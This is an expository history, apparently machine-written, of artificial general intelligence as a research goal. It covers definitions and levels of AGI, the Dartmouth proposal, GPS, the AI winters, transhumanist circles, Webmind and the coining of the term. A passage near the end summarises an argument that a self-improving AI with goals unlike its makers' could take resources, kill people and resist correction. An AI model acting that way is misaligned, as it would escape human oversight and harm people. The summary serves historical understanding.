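# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal: from fringe pursuit to mainstream lab programme

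## What AGI is, and what "fringe" and "mainstream" mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the broad range of mental work that people can do, rather than a single job such as playing chess. There is no agreed test for it. The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which traces the term's many meanings, notes that the leading AI companies nonetheless name AGI as their goal.

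People who held that goal earlier remember being dismissed. Ben Goertzel, whose book was the first prominent use of the term, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about real thinking machines in the 1990s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that the notion was "lunatic fringe" around 2010. Other researchers would roll their eyes and walk away, and a few of them applied to DeepMind for jobs years later. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, closed a press briefing on the company's newest model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

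Better machines explain some of the difference between Goertzel's memory and Brockman's greeting. But the people talking about AGI also changed, as did their funders and what they meant by the term. The change in meaning causes a lot of confusion.

### Narrow AI, AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system for one task or one family of tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds that such a system cannot transfer its learning to other tasks. For example, a chess engine's skill at chess does not help it with a contract.

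Definitions of AGI have little in common beyond breadth. Goertzel's early definition, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Legg's definition is the plainest and works well enough for a history. It describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

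Legg's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to, a gap that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised when they compared nine definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Researchers at the company have answered the question about people in two ways. Morris and colleagues compare a machine with adults who already have the skill in question, so its English prose would be compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A machine might well draft contracts better than most adults and worse than most lawyers, so whether it passes would depend on which group it is compared with.

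Most definitions of AGI now leave out physical tasks, though they did not always. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that, as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks, until AGI meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A forecaster in 2020 may therefore have been predicting something easier than a forecaster in 1970 was.

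"Human-level AI" is the older academic name for much the same goal. John McCarthy, who convened the field's founding workshop, used the term, as did Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer. Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that measures the fraction of ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. This has the advantage of showing gradual progress, whereas most discussions of AGI invite a yes-or-no answer.

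Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for machines that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Keep the Future Human requires such a machine to outperform a large group of top experts working together. The early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", but they kept the two ideas separate. Many people now conflate them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, complained to Musser that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or a soul.

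### Generality and skill

Separating generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) from skill (how well it handles them) clears up much of the confusion about AGI. A pocket calculator is strong but narrow, because it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were general but weak. They would attempt almost any question a person could type, and they answered most of them badly. Neither kind of system is a step towards the other.

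Morris and colleagues turned this into a grid. Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows grade performance:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
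| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess engine Stockfish | None |

(Below all of these sits a "No AI" row, which is where they file calculator software. A purist should therefore take Stockfish as the example of superhuman narrowness.)

A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. It can write a competent short essay, or even beat every human at something, and still rank as "emerging" because it is weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. Informed people could therefore disagree in 2023 about whether the same chatbot was AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that it was, because they saw generality as the key property and thought language models had it. Morris and colleagues replied that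 breadth without reliable performance is not enough. Both sides could accept the same facts about the chatbot; they differed over whether "AGI" covers the whole general column or only the part above some level of skill. The examples in the grid are now three years old and don't cover the models of 2026, but the disagreement continues.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that two columns are too few and propose five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two schemes, explains that the five-degree scheme depends on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism seems right, since a program that handles every kind of office document is broader than a chess engine and narrower than a clerk. But counting tasks is also a problem, because machine-learning researchers use "general"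 in several senses. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. One sense describes a system that already performs many tasks, while another describes a system that engineers could train for any task, even if it currently performs none.

Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", Alison Gopnik told Scientific American; different abilities can even trade off against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly. If Gopnik is right, there is no single inner faculty for engineers to discover. A machine might still meet Legg's definition, which requires only that it can do the range of things people do, by acquiring many separate abilities.

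### The methods behind the later history

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A training algorithm gradually changes those numbers over many examples to reduce the network's errors, so the network can learn to distinguish cats from dogs without anyone writing the rules for doing so.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. David Silver of DeepMind thought this method alone might lead to AGI. On *DeepMind: The Podcast*, his colleague Raia Hadsell asked where anyone would find a reward rich enough to drive all that learning.

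A large language model is a deep network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, a task that seems as narrow as chess. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that good prediction requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so training on this one task produces a system that people can give open-ended requests.

### Five marks of fringe and mainstream

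Recollection is weak evidence of how a field once regarded an idea. Goertzel and Legg both bet early on AGI, and a story of early ridicule flatters anyone whose bet later looks good. The same goes for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in the company's *Ten years* (2025) that the founders had set out to do something "crazy, unlikely, and unprecedented". Loud announcements are not much better as evidence that a field has accepted an idea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of corporate writing about AGI, points out that a claim with no weight from an anonymous blogger becomes part of a collective vision when the head of the firm building the system makes it. It is safer to use signs that leave a record regardless of the stories people tell about them. The later sections apply five such signs to each period in turn.

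Judged by who employs its adherents, a goal is fringe when they pursue it in their spare time or at institutes they had to found themselves, and mainstream when large, established employers hire for it by name. Universities alone are a poor guide. According to a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a leading scientific society in the field, academia does not develop the leading models, because of their scale and cost.

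A shift in funding from small gifts by believers to large sums from investors with no prior attachment to the idea indicates that AGI has moved from the fringe towards the mainstream. Investors' motives can be mixed, however. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 as meant to fund the pursuit of AGI "among other objectives", and an investor may care much more about those other objectives. Contract terms that mention AGI are therefore stronger evidence than the amount invested.

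Where research appears helps show whether it is fringe or mainstream. Self-published books, mailing lists and conferences that adherents run for each other are signs of a fringe. Morris and colleagues published their grid in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. A year later, the same conference published a sixteen-author paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues opposing AGI as a goal. Hostile papers are also evidence of mainstream status, because they show that other researchers hold the goal. The AAAI report gives AGI one of its 17 chapters (Smith 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*).

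**The career risk of admitting the aim.** This is the hardest of the five to observe, since people who kept quiet left no record. The AAAI panel, which comes from outside the circle of AGI enthusiasts, recalls that before the rise of deep learning even many machine-learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress its statistical rigour. Adding "general" is unlikely to have made the label more acceptable. Altman places the change after the release of the language model GPT-4, when he says AGI was suddenly "no longer a crazy thing to consider".

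One measure of how mainstream AGI has become is whether governments plan around it. Scientific American reported in 2024 that some official strategies already referred to AGI, but a budget, a legal duty or a contingency plan should count for much more than a reference. On the day of Brockman's announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of new models was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. Policy organisations outside government had gone further. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a report on AGI and global risk from the programme that also handles nuclear war and pandemics.

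These marks can diverge, as they did in 2025, when investors were putting billions into the pursuit of AGI but most researchers in an AAAI survey did not put it first. The AAAI panel surveyed 475 AI researchers, about two-thirds of them academics. According to the summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, and 23% chose the reverse. Respondents had to choose between the two aims even though they might want both, so the 77% were not necessarily opposed to AGI.

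The marks of fringe and mainstream status, such as jobs and grants, do not measure merit either, because researchers can neglect good ideas and crowd into bad ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt aims that lack scientific or social justification, and they count economic definitions of AGI among them. Their paper also contains an example of the opposite mistake, in which most of the field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that proved wrong.

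### An aim the field had already held once

AGI began as a central goal of AI research, so any account of its return to the mainstream has to explain first how it left. Morris and colleagues trace the ambition of human-level intelligence to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI research, and to the proposal that McCarthy and others wrote for it a year earlier. According to AAAI, over-promising then brought on a series of "winters", after which researchers learned to avoid speculation about the future and left it to philosophers such as Bostrom.

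The name partly reflects that departure. Mitchell told Scientific American that it caught on around 2000 among computer scientists who thought colleagues working on projects like Deep Blue had strayed from the field's aim, and who wanted "to get back to that original goal". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the name as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research. Bryson adds that much of the supposedly lesser work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence, which would mean that some of the researchers accused of abandoning the general goal helped to revive it.

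## 1950 to the 1990s: the founders aim at general intelligence and their successors retreat

The goal that those researchers wanted to get back to is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork for computing, liked the format because questions could come from "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His own specimens ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. (The imagined respondent declines the sonnet, spends thirty seconds on the sum and gets it wrong, as a person might.)

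Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. His larger hope, for which he gave no date, was that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind by hand, so he suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. The teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments, an idea that anticipates reinforcement learning. The proposal also shows how general his aim was, since a child can learn almost any trade.

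Turing (1951) set out the argument behind this confidence in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme. A digital computer with the right program and enough storage can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is a machine whose behaviour is calculable in principle, a computer can imitate a brain too. Turing acknowledged that the brain might not be predictable in that way, that imitating it would probably take at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester computer, and that nobody knew how to write the program. He also declined to offer the usual comfort that some human trait will always be beyond machines, and he worried about what would become of people if machines thought better than they did.

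### The Dartmouth proposal

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, sought a grant to pursue the same ambition. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted ten people to spend two months working on machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not the computers' capacity.

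"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, more than half of it for six salaries of $1,200. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks, and foundation officer Robert Morison told John McCarthy the grant was "a modest gamble" on a field that was still hard to grasp.

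The Dartmouth summer project produced little. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalls that most participants came for short periods that didn't all overlap, and that there was "no real joint work". The project's more lasting effect was to give the field its name, artificial intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the project's four proposers, had wanted a modest title for a volume of papers he was editing with McCarthy, and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian and decided to "nail the flag to the mast" when naming the summer project.

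People who wanted to build general intelligence were already arguing about whether to admit it, and admitting it carried some risk. McCarthy recalled that IBM tolerated AI until 1959 and then opposed it until about 1983, which probably hurt the career of Nathaniel Rochester, another of the proposers. But when McCarthy and Marvin Minsky asked to start an AI laboratory in 1958, their request met with enthusiasm. The field was tiny, but general intelligence was its normal goal, and the researchers pursuing it had jobs at leading universities.

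### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the most direct early attempt at generality. Their General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described, kept the method of solving problems separate from knowledge of any particular problem. A user had to supply a description of the present state and the goal, a list of permitted actions (called operators) with the conditions for using each, and a table showing which operators affect which kinds of difference. GPS then went round a loop:

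1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Use the table to choose an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and return to the first step. If they don't, make meeting those conditions a subgoal, and run the whole procedure on the subgoal first.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs, small, medium and large, sit in a pile on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

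Suppose the table ranks the position of the largest disc as the most important difference. GPS compares the two states and finds the large disc on A instead of C. The operator "move the large disc to C" would fix that, but the other two discs are on top of it, so moving them to B becomes a subgoal. The most important difference is now that the medium disc is on A instead of B. The small disc is on top of it, so GPS sets a further subgoal of moving the small disc to C. That move is legal, so the program can work back up its stack of goals: small to C, medium to B, small to B, large to C. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place, and the same reasoning gives small to A, medium to C, small to C. This solves the puzzle in seven moves, the minimum.

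GPS depends heavily on the ranking of differences here. If the table put the smallest disc first, GPS would move it to C, where it would block every other disc, and would keep undoing its own progress. Few real problems come with a good ranking. Often several operators seem to reduce the difference, and sometimes the right step seems to increase it at first. If ten actions look plausible at each step and the solution takes twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and a machine that checks a million of them a second needs about three million years. A computer ten times faster can search only one step deeper in the same time.

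This problem is called the combinatorial explosion. A better table reduces the choices, but somebody has to write one for each new kind of problem, so GPS ends up relying mostly on the specialised knowledge it was supposed to keep separate. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell, after these first programs, concentrated increasingly on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on that theory in the last decade of his life, through a system called Soar.

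### The predictions

Simon expected faster progress. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. This forecast is also famous, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a journalist's profile rather than from anything Minsky published, and according to histories of the field, he complained that the magazine had misquoted him.

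Simon's forecast does not depend on a reporter's account, and other researchers objected to such claims at the time. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that every now and then somebody found a general scheme for intelligent behaviour and believed that any problem would fit into it. This belief had led to published predictions about GPS and a later programming language, PLANNER, that turned out to be wrong. McCarthy still expected that one such scheme would "eventually prove adequate", but he wanted their inventors to express their hopes more carefully.

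The founding documents had made more careful claims. Rochester wrote in 1955 that it was unclear "how many years or generations" it would take to give a machine originality, and McCarthy and colleagues had already pointed out that trying every possible answer is inefficient. The combinatorial explosion did not surprise them. The optimists overestimated how far general-purpose shortcuts would limit it, and the early success of programs like GPS encouraged that mistake.

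Meanwhile, everyday work became narrower for practical reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, explains that in the early 1960s a vision researcher had to photograph a scene on film, make a print, wrap it round a drum and spin the drum past a light sensor. Many researchers therefore worked in "blocks worlds", where the program received a description of some toy blocks and had to reason about them or plan how to stack them. Brooks insists that they saw this work as a way to make progress on problems that would later matter for human-level intelligence, not as an ambition in itself.

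### The Lighthill report and the first winter

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, whether research in artificial intelligence was worth funding. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four researchers.

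Lighthill accepted two kinds of AI research in his survey, although it is remembered as an attack on AI in general. One was work that automated particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, though he found progress on speech recognition and translation very disappointing. The other was computer modelling of the nervous system. He argued that automation had more in common with engineering, and brain modelling with biology, than either had with the other, so AI could be a single field only if something joined them. The candidate was "building robots", his term for making devices that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought this work had the poorest results and the weakest reasons behind it. Without it, AI splits into two subjects that a council can fund separately, neither of which aims at general intelligence.

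McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so looking ahead can be studied separately from engineering and biology. I think the whole dispute depends on this point, and that McCarthy had the stronger argument in principle.

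His position was weaker in practice, because he conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how it did it.

The council also had mixed motives. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, were both pressing for money to buy expensive American computers, and that the council steered Lighthill strongly towards the findings it expected. Members of the Edinburgh group were also quarrelling. Its director, Donald Michie, defended the work passionately, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill and coined the term "cognitive science" for the study of the mind with computers as a tool. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, and the academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

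In the early 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA, the field's main funder, moved from open-ended support towards projects with a stated military use. The founders kept their standing, and Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975. But it had become hard for younger researchers to get funding to work on intelligence in general.

### Expert systems and the second winter

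Lighthill was disappointed that programs succeeded only when people put in detailed knowledge of the subject. In the 1980s companies made a business of such programs, called expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules and chains them together to reach a conclusion. An early example, DENDRAL, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Later, the Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts.

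Such a program could save a lot of money, but its rules about computer parts were useless for chemistry, and it had no common sense for handling cases the rules didn't cover. Whenever the product range changed, someone had to write and test more rules.

Governments nevertheless hoped for something broader. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would draw logical inferences on many processors at once and eventually converse in ordinary language. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which revived public funding for AI under the cautious name of "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The Japanese project built working parallel machines, but none could converse as its planners had hoped. The commercial AI boom was also over by the time the project ended. The market for specialised AI computers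 collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work, and many companies gave up expert systems that cost too much to maintain.

The first AI winter had mainly hurt research on general intelligence, but the second hurt a narrow product, so people working on narrow problems could also promise too much.

### Rewards for single tasks

A measure of progress that outsiders could check did offer some protection. From the late 1980s DARPA ran a kind of contest in speech recognition, in which every team worked on the same recordings and testers counted the words each system got wrong. A sponsor could see from one year to the next whether the systems it funded were improving. General intelligence had no equivalent of this word error rate, so a student who wanted a publishable result had good reason to choose speech.

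Specialisation completed the retreat from general intelligence. Brooks describes groups leaving the mainstream to set up their own journals and conferences, where reviewers would understand the history of their particular problem. Soon nobody could keep up with AI as a whole. Computer vision alone had at least four major conferences a year and half a dozen journals.

Brooks denies that AI researchers retreated from the goal. He maintains that they were all ultimately interested in general human intelligence, however narrow their results looked. He knew many of them and may be right about what drew them to the field. But by the 1990s, conference acceptance and funding depended mostly on performance at particular tasks, not on researchers' private motives.

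Nils Nilsson, himself part of the AI establishment, objected to this. In his 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to get there by building general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than by automating one job after another with special-purpose programs. His proposal is close to Turing's child machine.

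His employment test follows from this. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so his goal still included physical work. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, ranks the test as harder than one requiring a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. However, thousands of separate programs could together pass the employment test, each doing one job, without any of them being general. Only Nilsson's separate argument for educable systems rules this out. Organisers of the later AGI conferences adopted his test as a practical target.

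### Whether the retreat was a failure of nerve

Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, suggest that researchers scaled down their ambitions because they realised that nobody knew how to make the leap to general intelligence. In their view, this was the right decision, because researchers then made progress on the smaller problems.

The tools that came out of this research support their view. Game-playing programs gave the field tree search, which systematically explores possible moves, and an early form of reinforcement learning. Brooks traces a line from that early form to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go. In the 1980s, researchers developed backpropagation, the method deep learning still relies on to calculate how to adjust a neural network during training. Longuet-Higgins, who had declined to defend AI as a subject, later wrote computer vision algorithms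 that, by Bushell's account, laid the groundwork for much of today's image recognition.

Some narrow work, such as the rule lists of expert systems, contributed little to the general models that came later. And specialists developed some of the best tools from ideas that the founders had proposed with general intelligence in mind. Neural networks were on the Dartmouth agenda, and Turing had tried teaching a machine by reward.

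Alpcan and colleagues defended the retreat from general intelligence but underestimated what it could achieve. They predicted that incremental mainstream research could not make progress on AGI until someone found a new starting point. Within six years, mainstream deep learning had produced general-purpose chatbots.

Researchers who kept pursuing general intelligence would also have lacked the means to build it. The computers of 1955 had at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory, and the founders were wrong to think that programming was the main obstacle. A laboratory that refused to specialise in 1975 would still have lacked the data and computing power on which later general systems depended. The charge has more force against the field of the 1990s, when computers were improving quickly but researchers still had little to gain from asking how those improvements might help with the general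 problem.

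## 1990s to 2009: transhumanists and independent researchers name the goal

While academic AI split into specialities, people outside it kept discussing machines with the full range of human intelligence. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They hoped that a machine cleverer than any scientist would cure ageing or settle space, so they valued general intelligence mostly as a means to such goals.

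Their central idea came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

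The argument depends on each machine finding the next improvement about as easily as its predecessor found the last one. If useful ideas about AI run out faster than the machines get smarter, the process slows down instead of exploding. Good had no way to tell which would happen.

Science fiction brought the idea to a wider public. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote novels as well as papers. Vinge noticed that writers got stuck when they tried to imagine the far future, because they couldn't portray minds much better than their own. In 1993 he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that other forecasts would fail at the same point, which he called the Singularity. He expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared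 before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached far more readers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century and extended the curve. He predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029 and that the Singularity would arrive around 2045. Faster hardware would still need the right software, and Kurzweil argued that scientists would copy the necessary methods from the brain.

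### Mailing lists and summits

Most of these people met online. The Extropians, a libertarian transhumanist group formed in California in the late 1980s, ran a mailing list where members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and AI. In August 1997 Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student, challenged another member's assumption that the first country with advanced nanotechnology would fail to win world dominion. Mark Grant mocked this by inventing posts from 1937 and 1337 that made the same claim about nuclear weapons and gunpowder. The exchange survives in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then 17 (Yudkowsky, 1997).

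He later ran a mailing list of his own, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". This was the top level of a scale he had devised to rate how strange a future a person can discuss calmly. The Singularity was at level four, so newcomers were expected to take the idea seriously already.

These lists were also a place to look for money. On 23 June 2001 Ben Goertzel sent SL4 a business plan for a company that would analyse genetic data with AI. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), he addressed the plan to people he had spoken to at the Extro 5 conference a week earlier about investing. He also sent it to the Extropians list.

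Nanotechnology enthusiasts formed another overlapping group. Members of the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on building things atom by atom, had debated since their first conference whether nanotechnology or AI would come first, according to the institute's *Nanotech and AI*.

The Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford in 2006, gave the subject a more respectable venue. Speakers at the first included Kurzweil and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted much of what Kurzweil predicted.

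### The Singularity Institute changes its purpose

Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its early funding. The institute later organised the summits, but its original plan was to build a superhuman AI itself as soon as possible. Yudkowsky believed at the time that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so more people would die the longer it was delayed.

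He gave up this belief over the next few years. In "Creating Friendly AI", a long document from 2001, he already argued that designers would have to build good goals into a machine deliberately. By the middle of the decade he and his colleagues were mainly trying to prevent a disastrous machine. (They renamed the institute MIRI in 2013.)

His argument, as he published it in 2008, starts from Good's intelligence explosion. A machine that can improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to react. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, so it could understand what people want without wanting it too. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, including the matter and energy people live on, so such a machine could kill everyone without hating them. Its makers could not correct it once it was much more capable than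 they were, so they would have to get its goals right beforehand.

The steps don't all depend on each other. Someone can accept that intelligence and goals are separate while expecting machines to improve slowly enough for people to notice and fix mistakes. The speed of improvement matters most for the conclusion that the designers get only one try.

Goertzel was for a time the institute's director of research (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*), but he disagreed with its approach. He told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that defining the problem as making "the first self-improving intelligent machines" friendly assumed too much. He wanted the discussion to include people who expected a different path. He also advised linking the work to engineering, because he couldn't recall when academic philosophers had last averted a major catastrophe.

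### Gubrud's warning

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a warning, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a Foresight conference. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, applied the phrase to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They had to be able to reason with general knowledge and replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

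Gubrud worried about an arms race. In the Cold War, countries' reliance on people limited how fast they could make weapons, because engineers get tired and soldiers sometimes resist orders. A fully automated arms industry would remove those limits, and since its factories could also build more factories, production could keep doubling. A country that started one doubling late would have half its rival's forces. Each side would have a strong reason to start first, and perhaps to attack first.

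He thought nuclear deterrence might not survive this and that countries would ultimately need a shared security system. The American planning documents he criticised covered the period to 2025 but did not account for AGI or advanced nanotechnology, so governments were not yet planning around the goal.

Gubrud used the phrase in passing and it didn't spread, but his definition has aged well. He defined the term by the work a machine can take over, much as OpenAI's charter does, whereas people trying to build such machines around 2000 often required more.

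### Webmind

Goertzel was one of them. He took his doctorate in mathematics rather than AI because computer science departments in the 1980s mostly offered narrow work. In 2001 he wanted "real AI", which he defined in *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001) as programs with general intelligence, self-awareness, autonomy, and integrated thought, perception and action.

In 1997 Goertzel moved to New York to build a thinking machine. His company, Webmind, got its first money early the next year from the family of a co-founder, the former market analyst Lisa Pazer, and later raised more from readers of a *Wall Street Journal* column about the firm. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalls that a partner at its first venture capital firm pitched it to others as a "cocktail party investment" that would make them rich if the machine worked and, if it failed, let them say they had been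 in on "a really interesting swindle". Webmind eventually had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil.

Goertzel thought of a mind as a large population of small programs, or agents, that look for patterns in the world and in each other. In the Webmind AI Engine, some agents found loose associations, such as two words that often occurred together. Reasoning agents used these associations to select what to reason about. Other agents created new concepts by a process modelled on natural selection, and the reasoning agents then chose which to keep.

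Language caused the most trouble. The team first tried having the system learn it only by extracting patterns from text. This worked badly, so they added grammatical rules written by linguists. Later they decided the system should learn as a child does, by acting in a simple world. Because it ran on a computer, it would understand a sentence about moving house by comparing it with moving a file between directories. They never got this part working.

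In early 2001, version 0.5 of Webmind Inc.'s engine combined all the modules for the first time. It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, and it had hundreds of settings that affected one another. The team could not run enough experiments to tune them. The dot-com crash had driven away customers, and an overseas media company pulled out of a planned investment after eight months of negotiation. In April 2001 Webmind announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely. The engine, which the company intended to have "true human-level intelligence", had been due in mid-2002.

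Goertzel blamed bad luck and poor marketing as well as slow research, and still considered the machine three-quarters finished. That estimate means little, because the team had written most of the planned code but had hardly begun to test whether it would think. A faster version might have shown that the design was wrong.

### "Artificial general intelligence"

Webmind's more lasting contribution was its former staff. Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters for a book about machines with broad, human-like intelligence, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people, since narrow AI is also real, and he did some of it himself. Kurzweil called the goal "strong AI", but this implied that all other AI was weak, and Goertzel points out in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Deep Blue was strong at chess. The philosopher John Searle had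 already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether computers can really have minds.

Around 2002 Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better name. Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel says it was either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur on the email thread, but his two written accounts both credit Legg, so that is the safer attribution. Pei Wang, who had also worked at Webmind, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the natural word order in Chinese, but the others disliked how its abbreviation would sound in English.

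Part of the name's appeal was its connection with psychology, where "general intelligence" is the common factor that IQ tests try to measure. Goertzel never loved the name, because he thought that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a clear definition of intelligence.

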